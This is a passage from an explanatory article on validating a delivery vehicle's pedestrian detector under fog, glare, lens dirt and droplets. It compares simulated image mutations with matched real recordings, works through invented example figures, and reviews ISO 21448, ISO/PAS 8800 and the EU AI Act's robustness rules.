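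Kitware, the company behind the toolkit, sounded more confident a week later when it addressed possible users. Its *NAML 2026* (2026), an announcement of talks at a naval workshop, said that engineers could use the toolkit to identify the boundaries of reliable performance without the cost of collecting new field data. A sweep of mutations finds a boundary in simulated conditions. Whether the real boundary is in the same place depends on how realistic those conditions are, which the developers were still checking.

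### A local check with matched scenes

The maker can find out how well mutation results predict performance for its own camera and streets by recording the same scenes in clear and degraded conditions. The scenes need to match so that only the conditions differ. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from one collection and tested them on bad-weather images from another, ACDC. Performance fell by up to 62.9% at night, and they attribute the losses solely to the environment. But the clear-weather scores came from the original collection, so the streets, cameras and mix of traffic changed along with the weather. They also found that buses were the most sensitive class, although their fog images contain only 23 buses.

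For the delivery vehicle, the check could work like this:

1. Choose 100 places on the routes and mark three positions at each, 20 metres ahead of the vehicle. Put a person or a realistic dummy there, in varied clothing.
2. Record every position in clear conditions and again in the degraded condition, with the same camera, position and clothes. For lens dirt, swap a clean lens for a dirty one within minutes. For fog, come back on a foggy day and measure the visibility.
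3. Apply the mutation to the clear recording at the severity measured in the real one.
4. Run the detector on all three versions with the same confidence threshold.
5. For each condition, compare the real loss with the simulated loss, and check whether the detector missed the same people.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) uses a similar design for classifiers, with synthetic corruptions and physical recaptures of the same 1,000 pictures. Two recordings of a street never match exactly, so the maker should also record some clear scenes twice. If the detector's result changes for 3% of people between two clear recordings, the maker shouldn't attribute a disagreement of that size to the mutation.

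Suppose the detector misses 1% of people in the clear recordings and the check gives these invented results:

| Condition | Missed in real condition | Missed with mutation | Real loss | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 24% | 10% | 23 points | 9 points |
| Droplets | 7% | 6% | 6 points | 5 points |
| Lens dirt | 5% | 12% | 4 points | 11 points |
| Fog, 200 m visibility | 28% | 30% | 27 points | 29 points |

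The mutation that simulates low sun is much too mild. In 300 positions, the detector misses 72 people in real low sun and 30 in simulated low sun. The difference of 14 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because positions at the same place resemble one another. The simulation also reproduces only 24 of the 72 real misses, or one third.

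The maker has to compare which people the detector misses, as well as the totals. The losses in real and simulated fog differ by just 2 points. But if the detector misses 84 people in real fog and 90 in simulated fog, and only 40 people are missed in both, the simulation fails to reveal 44 of the 84 real misses. The maker can use the mutation to estimate the loss in fog of this density, but developers should study the real failures before deciding what to fix.

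To correct a mutation, the maker should look for the physical cause of the disagreement. In low sun, the likely cause is automatic exposure, which a pasted bright disc doesn't imitate. Strengthening the glare until the detector misses 24% would make the totals agree for this detector, but the next version could react quite differently. It is better to match the images first, for instance by measuring how dark the pavement becomes, and then check whether the losses agree. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its rain and snow to match the statistics of real weather images. It notes that such a match doesn't show that rankings carry over, which is why the losses still have to be compared.

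The maker should base its corrections on 50 of the places and check them on the other 50. If the lens-dirt mutation's results still don't match the real ones at those other 50, the maker should drop that mutation and test the condition with real dirty lenses. The corrections also change the priorities. If the maker puts the real miss rates for low sun, droplets and lens dirt into the operational profile and leaves fog at its earlier 20%, the weighted failure rate rises from 2.7% to 3.6%, and low sun causes more than half of the misses.

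Fog will take the longest to check. At two minutes per position, 300 positions take ten hours, which is as much fog as one vehicle meets in 1,000 hours of driving. The maker may have to start with fewer positions, several vehicles, or a hall with artificial fog. If the mutation agrees with real fog at 300 and 200 metres of visibility, it is more credible at 100 metres but still unproven.

Faults such as dropped or repeated images in the data stream need no such comparison, because the detector receives exactly what it would after a real fault of the same kind. Only the timing and frequency need checking. For the optical conditions, the maker should run at least two different detectors on the matched recordings, because a mutation that predicts one detector's loss may be off by 15 points for another, as the generated snow was.

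## Using the results in the decision to deploy

In the matched recordings, the invented delivery vehicle's detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather, but between 5% (with a dirty lens) and 28% (in fog with 200 metres of visibility) in the other conditions. If the maker applies its limit of 2% to every condition, only clear weather passes. The maker can't justify deploying the vehicle everywhere it was designed to work, so it has to change the vehicle, restrict its use or wait.

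### Responses to a failed condition

*Improving the model* does not reduce the hours of service and needs no new hardware. It is worth trying if a person can still find the pedestrian in the recorded image. If low sun has turned the pedestrian's pixels pure white, no training can recover the lost information. The maker can check this by looking at the images of the 72 people the detector missed in real low sun. If a person can find 50 of them, retraining might lower the miss rate from 24% to about 7%, which is much better but still too high to pass. The maker would also have to repeat the clear-weather tests, because training on altered images can make a network slightly worse on clean ones.

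The other 22 people are a reason to *add a sensor*. Zendel and colleagues found that lidar usually keeps working when a camera is overexposed but often degrades in spray, so it would help more with low sun than on a wet road behind a lorry. For droplets and dirt, which together affect 11% of driving time, the better remedy is *lens cleaning*. If a washer blurs the view for three seconds, a vehicle at full speed travels 25 metres before the view clears, so it should wash the lens only when stationary.

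*Narrowing the operational design domain* (ODD) is quick, and excluding fog loses little operating time, since fog takes up only 10 of every 1,000 hours. At 400 metres of visibility, the detector found 98.2% of pedestrians, just above the required 98%. The maker would need about 29,000 independent pedestrians to have an 80% chance of proving that the detector meets the requirement there. At 500 metres, where the detector found 98.8%, about 1,600 are enough. Setting the limit at 500 metres rules out a few more misty mornings but makes the claim practical to test.

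A narrower ODD nearly always requires better *degradation detection* as well, because fog can arrive in the middle of a delivery. Detection also offers some protection against causes of degradation that nobody listed. Its drawbacks are needless stops and the risk that another driver hits the stopped vehicle in the fog.

The vehicle could also slow down instead of stopping. At 15 km/h it needs only 4.3 metres to stop, so detecting a pedestrian 10 metres away would be early enough. At that distance the pedestrian appears twice as tall as at 20 metres, and fog with 100 metres of visibility leaves 74% of the pedestrian's contrast instead of 55%. The maker would have to test this option separately, but it may be the best compromise for fog. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) describes a similar rule for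 a car that checks whether it is still on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. If its confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the car lowers its top speed and asks the driver to take over.

*Delay* is right when the failed condition is common, the possible harm is serious, and the maker can't prove before the launch date that any of the other remedies works. Waiting leads to more deaths only if the new vehicle is safer than the human drivers it would replace, and the tests have not yet shown this. The usual objection to delay, that human drivers also hit pedestrians, is therefore not enough to justify launching.

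### An argument for a limited deployment

Suppose the maker settles for dry daylight with at least 500 metres of visibility, a clean lens and no sun in the picture. That keeps about 80% of the driving time. It now has to write an *assurance argument*, which breaks the claim that the vehicle is safe enough into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. All the figures in this one are invented:

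| Claim | Evidence from mutations and simulation | Evidence from real recordings and trials | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection by 20 metres leaves room to stop | None | Longest stop on a dry closed road: 13 metres | People who step out closer than that |
| 2. In the permitted conditions, the detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians by 20 metres | 19 of 1,600 missed with fog added at 500 metres of visibility | 16 of the same 1,600 missed in the clear recordings | No real fog recorded at 500 metres; no wheelchair users |
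| 3. **Weakest step:** the vehicle recognises that it has left the permitted conditions, and stops in time | Succeeded in 291 of 300 altered sequences | Succeeded in 52 of 60 real sequences | Few real sequences, and worse results in them |
| 4. The remaining errors rarely endanger anyone | No collision in 100 random simulated drives | No emergency intervention in 1,000 hours with a safety driver on board | Too little driving to reveal rare accidents |

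The overall claim needs all four steps. Step 2 is fairly well supported, because 19 misses among 1,600 independent pedestrians put the miss rate below about 1.8% with 95% confidence. The lack of recordings of wheelchair users is a more serious gap than the lack of fog recordings, but the maker can close it within weeks and should do so before deployment.

The 1,000 hours of supervised driving in step 4 provide little evidence of safety. At no more than 30 km/h, the vehicle covers at most 30,000 kilometres in that time. Driving that far without an incident shows, with 95% confidence, only that the incident rate is below about one per 10,000 kilometres. Abbaspour and colleagues use a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. Demonstrating that on the road would take three million kilometres without an event, or at least 100,000 hours of driving. The remaining evidence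 has to come from mutations and simulation, so the comparison with real conditions is very important.

In step 3 the vehicle failed in 3% of the altered sequences but 13% of the real ones, so the mutations were too easy. With only 60 real sequences, the true failure rate could be as high as 23%. To judge how much this matters, Sahu and Carlan, in their study of test data, recommend a monitor that rejects inputs the tests didn't cover. They measure the leftover risk by the inputs that pass the monitor but still cause errors. If the delivery vehicle keeps driving through 13% of all bad conditions, it misses about 1.4% of pedestrians overall. At 23% it misses 1.7%, and without any restrictions it would miss 3.6%.

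Both restricted figures are below 2%, but they are averages. When the vehicle hasn't recognised low sun, it still has a 24% chance of failing to detect a person crossing the road. A maker that looks only at the averages could overlook this risk.

Suppose six of the eight real failures happened in low sun. The vehicle can calculate the sun's position from a clock and a map, so it can avoid driving into the sun without recognising glare in the image. After that change, the maker should record at least 149 new real sequences. If the vehicle stops in time in all of them, the maker can claim a success rate of at least 98% with 95% confidence. Until then, the evidence supports more driving with someone on board who can brake, but not driverless deliveries.

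### What standards and law require

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a perception system with a working camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a damaged sensor chip. The maker's mutation list includes both kinds of problem, so both standards apply to it.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, developers who follow ISO 21448 must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They can justify this level, for example, by comparing the system with a competent human driver or by showing that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They then turn the level into measurable targets for simulation, test tracks and public roads. The standard leaves the choice of mutations and severities to developers. Sahu and Carlan add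 that it expects test data to approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting such data.

Good targets are hard to write, even for specialists. In the hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues allow less than 1% loss of accuracy under satellite-positioning errors of 5 metres, "moderate" camera noise, and light to moderate rain or fog. Only the positioning error has a unit, so two testers could disagree about whether the system passes under the other conditions. Another requirement demands at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The system makes at least five checks a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each check counts as a classification, the 99% limit allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other allows only one. The researchers present the list as a proof of concept, but a manufacturer who copied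 it would have to decide which of the two limits to apply.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production road vehicles. ISO states in the introduction that it cannot provide detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document therefore concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument. Its stated aim is a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk, and it has sections on categories of evidence, virtual and physical testing, field data and renewed approval.

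ISO has listed ISO PAS 8800 as due for revision since February 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists June 2026 as the start of work on a companion report with worked examples, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

For more guidance, ISO/PAS 8800 refers readers to the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, in which a tester tries to prove that an output stays the same for every change within a stated range, such as any dimming of up to 10%. The series helps a maker choose a kind of test, but it doesn't set a pass mark for pedestrian detection.

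Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of robustness and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. They may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so a system that stops in fog could be as acceptable as one that can see through it. The article prescribes no mutations, severities or miss rates, and only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the difficulties of putting these provisions into practice, partly to help those who must write the missing standards.

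As of early October 2026, Article 15 is due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the article to these dates, partly because technical standards were late.

The delivery vehicle will probably never come under Article 15 directly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that only a few articles apply to products in Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 is not one of them. Section B contains the approval rules for cars and lorries, and the July regulation moved machinery there too, so the result is the same whether a small driverless vehicle falls under the vehicle rules or the machinery rules. For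 machinery, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the sector's own rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of such machines should watch those rules more closely than Article 15.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

Since neither the standards nor the law fix a method, much depends on the person who reviews the evidence. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A maker whose detector missed everyone in fog could truthfully tick "yes". A reviewer of the delivery vehicle should ask for more:

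| Item | Good answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mutation list | Signal path, hazard checklist and field records, with a reason for every deletion | The list matches the functions of a software library |
| Severities | Metres of visibility, degrees of sun height, milliseconds of exposure | "Level 3" |
| Excluded conditions | Each one's share of driving time, and how the vehicle avoids it | Someone at the depot is supposed to notice the weather |
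| Validity rate | No invalid image in a random sample of 300 | The testers inspected only the failures |
| Sample size | 1,600 pedestrians, with the number of clips and places | "75,000 altered images" |
| Worst case | 28% missed in fog with 200 metres of visibility, beside the weighted rate | A single average |
| Field comparison | Real and simulated losses at the same places, and whether the detector missed the same people | A correlation measured on other networks |

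The reviewer should also ask when the maker set the pass mark. If the 98% first appears in a document written after the test, it may just be the score the detector got. The reviewer should also ask how many versions of the detector the maker tested before this one. A detector that misses exactly 2% of pedestrians has about a 5% chance of passing a test designed for 95% confidence. If the maker submits 14 such versions, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

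Finally, the reviewer can pick 20 failures at random and look at the images. This takes half an hour and often reveals more than the summary, for instance that most of the missed people were children. If all the evidence comes from a toolkit such as NRTK, the reviewer can cite its developers' advice not to use it as the only source of validation.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the detector, camera, lens, image-processing software and region tested. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to operation. In EU law, by contrast, the new obligations will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. That legal threshold is a poor guide to when a maker should test, because a small change can have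 a large effect on the detector.

After retraining the model, the maker can rerun all the mutations and replay the matched real recordings in hours rather than weeks. The maker should keep some recordings that the developers have never seen for the final test before release.

A new camera or lens makes the old recordings unrepresentative. If a wider lens reduces the focal length from 1,000 to 800 pixels, an adult at 20 metres appears 68 pixels tall instead of 85. The maker can shrink the old images for a quick first check but has to record glare and droplets again, because their appearance depends on the lens.

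Changes to the image processing are the easiest to overlook, because they may arrive in a camera supplier's update that doesn't change the detector. Stored images have already passed through the old software, so replaying them can't show the effect of the new version. The maker should keep some raw sensor data and run it through each new version. Raw data can't show the effect of a new automatic exposure, which determines how much light the chip collects, so after such an update the maker has to repeat the low-sun recordings.

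A new *region* changes the operational profile and possibly the mutation list. At 50 degrees north, the midday sun in late December is about 17 degrees above the horizon. The delivery vehicle's camera has a field of view that extends to about 20 degrees above the horizon, so the sun appears in the image when the vehicle drives south around noon on a clear day. Avoiding low sun might reduce driving time by 8% over the year in one town and by much more in a northern winter.

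The maker should use field records to update the list of mutations even when the vehicle stays the same. Suppose that in the first six months, engineers find 40 missed pedestrians in the images that the fleet stores at random times. In 12 of these images, frost covers the edge of the lens, which nobody had listed, so the maker adds a frost mutation. In another 9, the dirt is thicker than the strongest level tested, so the maker extends the range. If low sun takes up 11% of driving time instead of the expected 8%, the maker corrects the profile and recalculates the weighted rate. The maker should also decide in advance which findings would lead it to take the fleet off the road, since that decision is much harder once customers are waiting for parcels.

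Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will need a formal plan for this kind of monitoring. The Commission must publish guidance on such plans by 2 September 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The maker should be slower to remove mutations than to add them. Once the vehicle no longer drives in fog, its records will contain hardly any pedestrians it missed in fog, however badly the detector would have performed. Parked vehicles can still record images in fog, and the developers can run each new detector on those images. If the results improve enough, the maker can apply to widen the ODD to include fog again, while keeping the fog mutations in the test.
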